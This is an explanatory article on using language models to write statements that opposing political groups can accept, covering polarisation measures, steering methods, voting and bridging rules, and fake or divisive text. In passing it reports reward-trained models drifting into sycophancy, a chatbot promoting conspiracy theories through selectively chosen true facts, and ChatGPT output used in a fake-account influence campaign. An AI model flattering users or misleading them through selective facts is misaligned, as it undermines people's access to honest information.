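# Generating unifying text with language models

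## Polarisation, and how a language model is steered

Unifying text is writing that people on opposing sides of a dispute can all accept, or that leaves them less hostile to one another. Mediators and committee chairs have long had to write it. Researchers now also use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to draft joint statements for divided groups, soften angry political messages and talk with partisans about the other party. Much of the research concerns Democrats and Republicans in the United States, and it uses terms from political science, where "polarisation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

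Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on issues such as taxation or abortion. Affective polarisation is the dislike and distrust between members of opposing political groups, whatever their positions on issues. Political scientists originally used "polarisation" only for distance on issues. Leininger, Grünewald and Buntfuß (2024), in *Ideological and Affective Polarization in Multiparty Systems*, trace the separate study of dislike to a 2012 article by Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes. The distinction matters for unifying text because a text may affect one kind of polarisation without changing the other.

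### Measuring distance on issues

In a two-party country such as the United States, the simplest measure of polarisation is the gap between the average Democrat's position and the average Republican's. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, calculate this gap by putting every survey answer on a scale from 0 to 1, finding the difference between the two groups' averages on each issue, and averaging those differences across all the issues. Suppose one group averages 0.3 on health insurance and 0.4 on abortion, while the other averages 0.7 and 0.5. The differences are 0.4 and 0.1, so the gap is their average, 0.25.

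Party averages can move apart even when nobody changes their mind, though. If conservative Democrats switch to the Republicans, the averages diverge while the country's opinions stay the same. Political scientists call this sorting. To get round it, Young and colleagues ignored party labels and had an algorithm divide people into two clusters by the similarity of their answers to 14 questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. The distance between the clusters grew from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, and effectively all of the growth came between 2008 and 2020. Sorting had increased as well. The left-leaning cluster moved further left, while the right-leaning one barely moved on average.

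Polarisation also includes perceived distance, which is how far apart people think the parties' supporters are. Americans tend to overestimate it. A survey can measure it by asking respondents where they think each side stands. Perceived distance can shrink without anybody's actual position changing, so it needs a separate measure.

### Measuring dislike

The standard measure of feelings is the feeling thermometer. An interviewer asks people to rate a group from 0 to 100, where ratings above 50 are favourable, ratings below 50 are unfavourable, and 50 is neither. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, compute affective polarisation as the rating a person gives their own party minus the rating they give the other party.

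ANES has asked a version of this question for decades. According to the University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*, a web page that charts the data, partisans' average rating of their own party barely changed between 1978 and 2024, from 70.7 to 70.1, while their rating of the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The gap grew from about 23 points to about 50, almost entirely because partisans came to dislike the other party more.

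The level depends on how people take the survey. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), an article on a political science website, reports that people who spoke to an interviewer in 2024 rated the other party 26 on average. People who filled in the survey on their own gave ratings about 6 to 8 points lower, presumably because people are reluctant to sound harsh in front of an interviewer. This gap probably explains most of the difference from the Arizona figure.

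The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the opposing one can also close in two ways, because they can warm to the opposing party or cool towards their own. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats' gap fell from 53.4 to 47.2 after a conversation with a chatbot, and Republicans' from 45.1 to 39.9. Most of the change came from a 4.3-point rise in warmth towards the outgroup (the group a person does not belong to, here the opposing party), while warmth towards people's own party fell by about one point. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, by Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), one version of the chatbot posed as a member of the participant's own party who disagreed with them. The gap narrowed by 3.1 points, but mainly because people cooled towards their own party. Few people would call that unity, so it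 is worth looking at outgroup warmth separately from the gap.

Good Authority warns against reading hatred into a low rating, since the question covers only favourability and warmth, and someone asked about "the Republican Party" may be thinking of its leaders rather than a neighbour. Fiorina (2024), a political scientist sceptical of the more alarming accounts, remarks that if society were so full of hatred, it would be surprising that "so many voters dare to leave their houses on Election Day". Giving a cold rating also has no consequences for the respondent.

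For this reason, researchers also use other measures. They ask people whether the other party's supporters are intelligent or selfish, or how they would feel if their child married one. They also observe behaviour, which is harder to dismiss as talk. In a study that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose between two applicants for a college scholarship, and about four in five partisans picked the applicant from their own party. Even when the other applicant had clearly better grades, the chance of a partisan choosing them never rose above 30 per cent. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) reviews the various measures and notes that having so many makes results from different studies hard to compare.

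Both kinds of measurement are more complicated with more than two parties, because a researcher must decide which parties to compare and whether a tiny party should count as much as a governing one. Leininger and colleagues add that affective polarisation drops steeply after an election, so results also depend on when it is measured.

### One kind without the other

Distance and dislike often rise together, and there is evidence that each feeds the other. They can still come apart.

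In *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, Levendusky and Malhotra (2016) randomly assigned 1,587 Americans to read one of three newspaper articles. One described the electorate as bitterly divided, another described it as moderate, and the third was about a popular television programme. People who read about a divided electorate then took less extreme positions on issues but disliked the opposing party more. Levendusky and Malhotra's explanation is that readers were put off by the quarrelling partisans in the article, backed away from their opinions, and held their behaviour against the other party in particular. Because the article combined disagreement with incivility, the experiment cannot show which of them increased the dislike.

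The opposite case comes from Reddit, a discussion website. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 6.9 million posts and comments in Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They scored the political slant of each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its phrases to those that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress. After the release, users who already leaned liberal wrote slightly more liberal comments and conservative-leaning users wrote slightly more conservative ones, while hostility and toxicity fell on both sides.

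This is the weaker of the two examples. The shift in slant was about 0.003 on a scale two units wide. Wang and colleagues call it substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side, but that is possible only because most comments have such similar scores. They measured what people posted, which may differ from what people believed, and their toxicity score picks up all rude language, whether or not it targets the other party. Still, the result is a useful warning that language can become more civil without positions moving closer together.

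### What a language model does, and four ways to steer it

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. During its initial training, called pretraining, it processes a very large amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word (or, often, the next fragment of a word). To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same request can produce different texts.

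Nothing in this procedure favours agreement, so a pretrained model given the first half of a political quarrel will most likely continue the quarrel. People who want unifying text have to steer the model in one of four ways.

The easiest way to steer a model is to write instructions in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Kim and colleagues used only this method. Their prompts instructed a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 which party to speak for and which side of the issue to take. But a prompt can have effects that its writer didn't intend. Theirs also instructed the chatbot to stay civil, and Kim and colleagues suspected that this was part of the reason people warmed slightly even to an opposing partisan who disagreed with them.

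Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on selected examples. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground for small groups. Its developers fine-tuned a pretrained model on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. The model then produces similar text without lengthy instructions. However, gathering the examples takes work, and the model's output will reflect the raters' tastes.

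A reward model takes a text and returns a number that predicts how much a person will like or agree with it. Developers train it on human ratings or rankings, and can then use it to score thousands of drafts when people are not available to read them. The Habermas Machine uses a personalised reward model, which takes one participant's written opinion and a draft statement and predicts how far that participant would agree with the draft.

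Developers also use reward models as a training signal, adjusting a chatbot until its answers score well. Wang and colleagues warn that this can produce sycophancy, a habit of endorsing whatever the user has just said, because people tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. They found that Reddit comments probably written with a model's help tended to echo the post they were answering. They think this explains why the two sides drifted apart, since people on Reddit mostly reply to their own side. A model trained to please each reader separately is therefore a poor mediator unless something forces it to please several readers at once.

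One way to get better text from a language model is to generate many candidates and keep the best. The Habermas Machine writes a batch of candidate statements, for example 32. Its reward model predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. All the improvement comes from this selection, since the writing model itself doesn't change. If the reward model misses some kind of flaw, a search through many drafts can easily select a statement that has it.

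These methods can be combined. The Habermas Machine uses fine-tuning, a reward model and selection, though Tessler and colleagues point out that one could build something similar from ordinary chatbots with suitable prompts.

### Reading the experiments

Researchers use a control condition to estimate what would have happened without a text. They randomly assign some participants to get something else, so a later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. Levendusky and Malhotra's television article is a clear example. Sometimes the comparison group also gets a treatment. Kim and colleagues compared their participants with people who had talked to an *agreeing* chatbot from their own party, so their figures show differences between conversations, not how a conversation compares with none. The weakest design is a before-and-after measurement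 with no comparison group, since people's answers may shift simply from being asked the same question twice.

The size of the difference is the effect size. Studies that use the same scale can report it in points. When scales differ, researchers often use Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the typical spread of people's answers:

d = (average in the treated group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

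The standard deviation measures how widely scores scatter around their average, and researchers normally pool it across both groups. By a rough convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, talking to an agreeing chatbot from the other party raised outgroup warmth by 4.27 points over the comparison group. If we assume, for illustration, that thermometer ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, d would be about 0.21. With bell-shaped scores, the average treated person would then be warmer than roughly 58 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

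The interview ratings in Good Authority's article fell by 22 points in 46 years, so even a small gain of 4.27 points would undo about nine years of decline if it lasted. But when Kim and colleagues surveyed the participants again at least four weeks later, the difference in warmth was no longer statistically significant, meaning they could not distinguish it from chance variation.

In a preregistered experiment, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results. Without that record, they can try twenty comparisons, find one that looks impressive by luck, and present it as the one they had planned. Kim and colleagues preregistered their study, but one of their analyses was not in the plan, and they labelled it exploratory. It pooled the conversations that defied partisan expectations and compared them with those that confirmed them. An exploratory result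 may well be true, but it deserves less confidence until someone repeats it.

### The question in three parts

Whether language models can write text that people on opposing sides will endorse depends partly on engineering and partly on whose approval counts.

Readers who approve of a carefully worded unifying statement may still keep the same opinions and the same low regard for the other party, or may warm to that party only briefly.

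It is unclear whether agreement or warmth should be the aim at all. Good Authority observes that the American parties have offered increasingly different visions of the country for years, and suggests it would be odd if voters did not cool towards the side they oppose. Leininger and colleagues note that distance between parties can encourage people to take part in politics, because it gives them a real choice. A model that writes persuasive common ground might reduce hostility that helps nobody, but it might also hide a disagreement that people have good reason to keep.

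## What makes a statement unifying

Whether a statement is unifying depends on the people it is meant to unify. "Everyone should be free to smoke at home" might satisfy every member of one group and divide another. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, found evidence of this with a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Their model wrote joint statements for groups of five people in Britain, and the researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from it without telling the group. Those members agreed with the statements about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, although both rated the quality of the writing about the same.

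Judging whether a statement is unifying also requires a way to combine different people's reactions. Suppose a group has six people in camp A and four in camp B. Everyone in A and nobody in B approves of statement X, while four people in A and two in B approve of statement Y. Both statements have 60 per cent approval, but most people would say that only Y brings the camps together at all.

Researchers have defined a unifying statement in at least four ways: as the one with the highest average agreement, the one with the highest agreement from the group's most reluctant member, one that both camps approve of, or one that belongs to the proportional veto core.

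### From the average to the minimum

Suppose each member of a group rates a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A social welfare function is a formula that combines these ratings into one score for the group. The obvious choice is the average, which economists call utilitarian. The other extreme is the minimum, the rating of whoever likes the statement least. Economists call this Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off member of society as well off as possible.

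Bakker and colleagues used a family of functions that runs from one extreme to the other:

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the ratings of the n members, and α (alpha) is the degree of inequality aversion. When α is 0, the formula reduces to the average. When α is 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the nth root of the product of the ratings replaces it. As α rises, low ratings count for more, and at infinity only the lowest rating matters.

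One of their groups discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. The model generated a statement supporting a ban in public places but not in private homes. Two members strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed, and the one who had wanted a total ban somewhat disagreed, which gives ratings of 7, 7, 5 and 3. The table compares this statement with a hypothetical one that all four members "somewhat agree" with.

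| Inequality aversion (α) | Actual statement (7, 7, 5, 3) | Imaginary rival (5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| 1 (product) | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 4.88 | 5.00 |
| ∞ (minimum) | 3.00 | 5.00 |

The rival overtakes the actual statement when α is about 1.6. We can't determine mathematically whether 1.6 is too much concern for the dissenter or too little. As Tessler and colleagues point out, designers can adjust the rule for combining preferences, for example to amplify a minority, so choosing a rule means choosing a view of fairness.

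Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, favour the minimum score across members when a group needs a single statement, because they think everyone should find a consensus statement agreeable. They represent each member with a language model rather than collecting ratings, and base the member's score on how likely that model would be to write the statement. This is a debatable measure of agreement, since people often endorse sentences they would never have written.

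The minimum also gives a lot of power to one stubborn person. If somebody strongly disagrees with every statement, all the statements score 1 and everyone else's preferences stop mattering. The minimum can't separate X from Y either if people only vote yes or no, because each has at least one opponent.

All these functions rely on the assumption that one person's 3 means the same as another's, which Bakker and colleagues made for simplicity. Tessler and colleagues call it questionable, and add that it may reward people who overstate how much they dislike something. The product also depends on how the answers are numbered. If the researchers labelled the same seven answers 0 to 6, a single "strongly disagree" would reduce the product to zero, however everyone else answered. The Habermas Machine uses rankings to avoid these problems, since they record only the order in which a person prefers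 the statements.

Bakker and colleagues tested how much the choice of α matters in practice by having their system select statements for the highest predicted average, product or minimum, and then asking people to rate them. No function reliably beat the others on its own measure. The only difference that chance could not easily explain was that statements selected for their average did better on the minimum than statements selected for their minimum. Bakker and colleagues suspect that selecting for the average already helps the reluctant members. Prediction error may also play a part, since a predicted minimum depends on the forecast for a single person. So the average and the minimum may often favour similar texts, at least in groups of four or five.

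### Approval in both camps

A bridging score measures support camp by camp. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define it as the lower of the two camps' approval rates:

bridging score = min(p_A, p_B)

For statement X, camp A's approval rate is 6/6 and camp B's is 0/4, so the score is 0. For statement Y, the rates are 4/6 and 2/4, so the score is 0.5. A large camp's approval cannot make up for a small camp's disapproval.

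That property was important to Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. In 2024 they worked with more than 100 peacebuilders: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They expected unequal turnout and did not want to turn people away to balance the numbers. They used the lowest approval rate across groups to help choose which of the participants' own statements to give a language model to work from. In the end, at least 84 per cent of the participants on each side agreed with each joint statement. Because the participants already worked for peace, the figure is weak evidence of what the wider Israeli and Palestinian publics would accept.

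Bridging can also be scored in other ways. Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements, multiplies the two camps' approval rates. A third formula adds the product of their rejection rates, so it is high whenever the camps respond alike. Statement Y scores 0.33 on the Polis formula and 0.5 on the third. A statement that all ten people reject scores 1 on the third formula but 0 on both the minimum and the Polis formula. Dong and colleagues prefer the minimum because it reflects shared endorsement rather than shared rejection, though the three formulas gave similar results in their data.

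Deciding what the camps are is a bigger difficulty. Konya and colleagues could have divided their participants by age, gender and religiosity as well as by nationality. But with that many groups, a statement that bridged the main divide might fail because of low approval in one small subgroup. That low figure might also be wrong, because nobody could vote on every statement and software filled in the missing votes. The researchers therefore drew up a second list using the formula behind Community Notes, a fact-checking feature on social media. The formula infers the main divide from how people vote. They then combined the two lists.

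The bridging score reduces to one of the earlier measures when the camps are as large or as small as possible. It equals the overall approval rate if everyone belongs to a single camp, and the judgment of the least approving member if each person is a separate camp. With two large camps, the score lies between these measures and can still miss some people's objections, such as those of half of camp B to statement Y.

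### The proportional veto core

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a definition that doesn't require dividing people into camps. A statement is unifying if it is in the proportional veto core, the set of statements that no coalition can block. Any group of people can form a coalition, but a small coalition needs a stronger case to block a statement than a large one does. They adapted the idea from work that Hervé Moulin published in the early 1980s. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) states the principle that any fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the candidates.

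To make this exact, imagine a pool of possible statements, each with a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. If the statements come from a language model, a statement's weight is the probability that the model will write it. A coalition can block a statement if there is a set of alternatives that every member prefers to it, and if

weight of the preferred set > 1 − coalition's share of the population + ε

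If ε (epsilon) is zero, a coalition of 30 per cent can block a statement only if its members agree that more than 70 per cent of the pool is better. A coalition of 80 per cent needs to agree on only a little over 20 per cent. Larger coalitions can therefore block more, and a small minority can block only a statement it finds worse than nearly everything else.

The members must all prefer the same alternatives. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows what can happen without this condition. One voter ranks three candidates a, b, c, and another ranks them c, b, a. The first voter can veto c and the second can veto a. Each also prefers some candidate to b, so if that were enough for a joint veto, no candidate would be left. But they prefer different candidates to b, so under Moulin's condition b, the natural compromise, survives.

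Raising ε makes a statement harder to block, and a statement's critical epsilon is the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it. To calculate it, one adds each coalition's share of the population to the weight of the alternatives its members all prefer, then subtracts 1. The largest result is the critical epsilon, or zero if every result is negative. For example, if 40 per cent of people all prefer the same 75 per cent of the pool to a statement, and no other coalition gives a larger result, the statement's critical epsilon is 0.15. Chooi and colleagues interpret the critical epsilon as the fraction of voters one would have to ignore in each coalition to prevent a veto.

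With a finite list of equally weighted statements, the core always contains at least one. But a language model can produce a practically endless supply, in which case the core may be empty. Chooi and colleagues give the example of an infinite series in which everyone prefers each statement to those before it, so the whole population can always unite behind a later one. Any positive ε solves the problem, because the statements that pass always make up at least a fraction ε of the pool.

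A simple elimination procedure finds a member of the core for a finite list. With 100 statements and 99 people, each person in turn strikes out the remaining statement they like least, leaving one survivor. In any coalition of, say, 30 people, each member struck out a different statement that they like less than the survivor. Excluding those 30 statements and the survivor itself, at most 69 statements remain that the whole coalition could prefer to the survivor. A coalition of 30 out of 99 people would need at least 70 to block it. The same argument works for a coalition of any size.

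### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

Chooi and colleagues use an extreme example to compare the veto core with the Schulze rule, the voting rule inside the Habermas Machine. A language model that usually writes neutral statements, but insults a minority one time in a hundred, has produced 99 neutral statements and one insult. Of 100 voters, 51 slightly prefer the insult to the neutral statements, while the other 49 prefer any neutral statement to the insult. No voter minds which neutral statement wins.

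Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, starts from voters' rankings and compares every pair of options head to head. If one option beats each of the others, it wins. Sometimes there is no such option, because the majorities run in a circle. Suppose nine people vote on A, B and C:

- Four people rank them A, B, C.
- Three people rank them B, C, A.
- Two people rank them C, A, B.

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. To break this cycle, the rule also counts indirect victories through a chain of wins. A chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its weakest win. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, more than the 5 of C's direct win over A. A's direct win over B also has a strength of 6, more than the 5 of B's chain to A through C, so A wins overall.

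The insult beats every neutral statement by 51 to 49, so we don't need any of these steps to see that it wins under the Schulze rule.

Under this rule, adding copies of an option also does not affect whether that option or a rival wins. Chooi and colleagues say the Habermas Machine's designers chose the rule for this property. It seems useful for language models, which often write many near-identical drafts, because the number of drafts should not decide the election. In this example, however, it makes the 99 neutral statements count as one option, so the contest is effectively between neutrality and the insult, and a majority of two votes settles it. Chooi and colleagues add that the protection is fragile because it applies only to exact copies, so drafts that are merely similar can still affect the result.

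The copies make a difference under the veto core. The 49 opponents all prefer the neutral statements, which make up 0.99 of the pool. They can block the insult because they need a set with a weight above only 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. The insult's critical epsilon is 0.49 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.48. Any minority of more than 1 per cent, here as few as two people, could block it. The majority cannot block the neutral statements, because it would need a set with a weight above 0.49, and its members prefer only the insult, which has a weight of 0.01.

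*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives a related guarantee. With n voters and m candidates, the core never contains a candidate that more than n/m voters rank last. With 100 voters and 100 candidates, two last-place rankings are enough to exclude a candidate.

This is a worst case, and the Habermas Machine does not normally behave this way. Tessler and colleagues report that its first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minorities extra weight. Chooi and colleagues reply that such findings hold only on average, whereas a minority needs protection in its own group's discussion. In their simulations, the Schulze rule usually chose statements close to the core, though those chosen by a veto-based rule were closer. The argument for the veto core therefore rests mainly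 on its guarantee, and less on evidence that the Schulze rule usually goes wrong.

### Which statements count as alternatives

The guarantee depends on which statements are in the pool. If the model wrote insults half the time, the neutral statements would have a weight of only 0.5, and the minority would need more than half the population to block an insult, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

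The same is true when the population is evenly split. Suppose half prefers statement P and the other half prefers statement Q. If P has a weight of 0.6 and Q has a weight of 0.4, the supporters of P can block Q because 0.6 is more than 0.5, but the supporters of Q cannot block P. If the weights are swapped, only the supporters of Q can block the other statement.

This gives considerable power to whoever chooses the model and writes its prompt. Blair and Larson criticise more broadly systems that generate statements first and apply a fair voting rule afterwards. Participants no longer have to choose from an organiser's list, but the language model may have a similar influence over the agenda, and it is hard to see how that influence works.

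Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights must be acceptable to the voters. They argue that ordinary voting rules also involve a choice of weights, because a rule that treats all options alike gives them equal weight. That choice can be a bad one. In one of their examples, the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and ninety-nine voters like only 0 while one voter likes only 1. Equal weighting then gives practically all the weight to numbers that nobody wants.

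They suggest several better sources for the pool. One is a model with only its initial training, since such models seem more politically moderate than those trained further. Another is a model fine-tuned to be neutral. A third is the population itself, which they used in their experiments. They picked voters at random and had a model write a statement from each one's point of view.

Drawing the pool from the population can bring the original problem back, even though it sounds the most democratic option. Suppose the 51 people who like the insult contribute only insulting statements and prefer all of these to anything neutral. Insults now make up 0.51 of the pool. The majority can block every neutral statement, because it needs the statements it prefers to have a weight of more than 0.49. The minority needs more than 0.51 to block an insult, and its preferred statements have a weight of only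 0.49. Chooi and colleagues prove a similar result for weights that reflect how much voters value each statement. If a majority ranks the same statement first, and that statement accounts for more than half of the total value voters place on all statements, it is the only member of the core. The veto core therefore protects minorities from a united majority only if the pool doesn't simply reflect the population.

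### When the definitions disagree

We can compare all four definitions by having the ten people from the start of this section rate statements X and Y and a new statement, Z. Everyone in camp A rates X at 7, and everyone in camp B rates it at 2. The people who approve of Y rate it at 6, and the rest rate it at 3. Z is so bland that everyone rates it at 4, which is neutral. People prefer whichever statement they rate higher, and a rating of 5 or more counts as approval.

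| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bridging score | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Critical epsilon, equal weights | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Critical epsilon, X has half the weight and Y and Z a quarter each | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

X has the highest average rating because camp A's enthusiasm outweighs camp B's dislike. Z has the highest minimum rating, although nobody endorses it. Vague wording could produce ratings like Z's, and a designer who looked only at the minimum might mistake indifference for common ground. Y has the highest bridging score.

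The veto core agrees with the bridging score when the three statements have equal weight. Camp B can block X by pointing to the other two statements, and the four people in camp A who like both X and Y can block Z. But if the model writes X half the time, only X is left in the core, even though no one in camp B supports it. Camp A is now large enough to block Y and Z, and camp B is too small to block X.

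The bridging score and the veto core can also disagree when a minority is spread across the camps. Suppose that 90 per cent of each party supports a plan to ban cars from a town centre. The other 10 per cent of each party cannot walk far, and they rank the plan below everything else in the pool. The plan has a high bridging score of 0.9, but if the alternatives make up 95 per cent of the pool, these residents can block it, with a critical epsilon of 0.05. A bridging score would reflect their objection only if someone had treated them as a camp.

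A single objector may not be enough to remove a statement from the core. In a population of 100 with 100 equally weighted statements, a person who ranks a statement last prefers exactly 0.99 of the pool to it. Blocking requires more than 0.99, so the statement stays in the core if nobody else objects. But that person may rate the statement 1, which would give it the worst possible minimum rating.

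A statement can be in the core without people approving of it. In the example with two voters, the compromise b stays in the core even if both dislike it, because rankings show only that each voter likes another option less. Several statements may also have a critical epsilon of zero. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing among them by Borda score, which gives a statement more points the higher people rank it. This would favour the more popular statements in the core, but a group that wants endorsement would still have to ask its members whether they accept the winner.

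A lottery can also treat both camps fairly without finding a unifying statement. For groups that will accept a random draw, Blair and Larson propose choosing the odds that maximize the product of everyone's expected scores. If the six members of camp A value only one statement and the four members of camp B value only another, the odds are 60 to 40. No coalition could do better by allocating its proportional share of the probability itself, and Blair and Larson see this as a kind of consensus on the lottery. But whichever statement is drawn, one camp will get nothing it values.

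## How unifying text differs from divisive and fake text

All four definitions depend on how people respond to a statement. None of them takes account of whether the statement is true or who is really behind it. A lie can win over both camps, and a crowd of invented people can applaud a sensible compromise. Telling unifying text apart from divisive and fake text therefore takes three separate questions:

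- Is the text true?
- Is its source genuine, meaning that whoever appears to be speaking really is?
- How do opposing groups respond to it?

People who study propaganda already distinguish whether a message is true from where it comes from. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) draws on the European Union's concept of foreign information manipulation, which covers deliberate, coordinated deception. A campaign can therefore be manipulative even if every message in it is accurate.

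A text written by a machine can still have a genuine source if readers know a machine wrote it. Telling them may also make them more open to opposing views. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments in which everyone read the same argument against their own view on a policy. Those who thought an AI had written it were more open to it than those who thought a person had, and in one experiment they were also less hostile to the other side. Zakary Tormala, one of the researchers, warns that the same openness could help misinformation spread.

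### Three hard cases

The table gives the answers for an accurate statistic chosen to inflame, an invented enemy that unites everyone, and a network of fake accounts that all claim to agree. It also includes an openly mediated group statement for comparison.

| Text | True? | Genuine source? | Response of opposing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group statement from open mediation | Needs checking | Yes | Both approve |
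| Inflammatory statistic, posted by a real resident | Yes | Yes | Probably split |
| The same statistic, posted by a fake resident | Yes | No | Probably split |
| Invented enemy | No | Yes or no | Both approve |
| Fake accounts that profess agreement | Yes or no | No | Unknown |

*“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real case much like the fake resident's statistic. A group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, generated comments and comic strips blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted them on X beside links to legitimate news stories about electricity prices. The operators posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds, so the posts misrepresented who was speaking even though the news stories were real.

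It is less clear that the posts were divisive. A complaint about household bills may well appeal to both parties, so a text that foreign operators wrote to inflame a debate could in principle get a good bridging score. Because readers may not respond as the writer intended, only measuring their responses can show whether a text divides them.

Text can also mislead by presenting only selected facts, even if they are accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. An automated fact-checker gave its claims an average accuracy score of 85.6 out of 100 and rated only 5.9 per cent of them as clearly false. The theories were overwhelmingly false, but participants' belief in them rose by 4.55 points on a 100-point scale.

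Text that unites people against an invented enemy is harder to classify. Suppose Democrats and Republicans in a town both wrongly come to believe that a secret society is poisoning the river. A statement denouncing the society would have a bridging score near 1, and the two parties might even warm to each other, so the statement is unifying by the response test. It seems better to call it unifying and false than to redefine "unifying" to mean "good".

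If the enemy is a real group, such as migrants, that group also counts as a camp. Almost none of its members will approve of the text, so the bridging score will be close to zero if it includes them. A fictional enemy cannot object, so only checking whether the text is true will catch the problem. Readers' approval cannot replace that check. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated a chatbot's arguments higher in quality, and found it more collaborative, when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

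Fake accounts can give false evidence that people approve of a text, even when the text itself is accurate and mild. Statement X from the earlier example has a bridging score of 0 because none of camp B's four members approve of it. If someone adds six fake accounts that pose as members of camp B and approve of X, camp B's approval rate becomes 6/10 and the score rises to 0.6. X now scores higher than statement Y, the honest compromise, which scored 0.5, although no real member of camp B has changed their mind. A false report of what a real group agreed also gives false evidence of approval.

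### Why a detector cannot set the goal

Software that detects polarising text might seem to offer a shortcut: generate many drafts and keep whatever the detector passes. SemEval, a yearly competition in language analysis, shows why this doesn't work. For its 2026 polarisation task, Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 9*, gave research teams more than 110,000 texts in 22 languages, mostly from social media. The teams' systems had to do three things:

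- decide whether a text was polarised
- identify the kind of division, such as political, religious or ethnic
- identify the rhetoric, from a list of stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation, extreme language, lack of empathy and invalidation (denying a group's identity or existence)

People had labelled the texts beforehand. Under the guidelines in Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues' *POLAR* (2025), which introduced the dataset, a text counts as polarised if it clearly shows negative attitudes towards an outgroup or blind support for an ingroup. Stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation and intolerance also count. A text with none of these signs is labelled "not polarised".

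The systems did fairly well at the first task, telling polarised texts from unpolarised ones. The organisers scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the two classes equal weight. Equal weighting matters because 91 per cent of the Khmer texts were polarised, so a system could be right nine times in ten by labelling every text polarised. The best scores ranged from 0.73 in Italian to 0.93 in Chinese, with English at 0.83. Identifying the rhetoric was much harder, and the best system for Bengali scored only 0.28.

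The human labels were themselves uncertain. On scales where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the labellers scored 0.10 in German, 0.39 in English and 0.83 in Khmer. Naseem and colleagues argue that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in what counts as polarising. This is plausible, but it still means that systems have less reliable labels to learn from in languages where agreement is low.

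Even a perfect detector of polarised text would not define a goal for a text generator. The German examples of unpolarised text include "CO2 is good for plants" and "Sounds like long COVID to me". A weather forecast would also pass, as would Statement Z, which everyone rated as neutral and nobody endorsed. If developers rewarded a model only for avoiding the polarised label, it could succeed by writing platitudes or nothing. A filter for false text has the same weakness, because it would accept true text that unifies nobody, such as a multiplication table.

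The label also leaves out the reader's reaction, as *Lingo_Research_Group at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Kadasi, Tiwari and Singh, 2026), an entry in the competition, points out. It describes the speaker's language and framing, whereas unifying text is defined by how the reader reacts.

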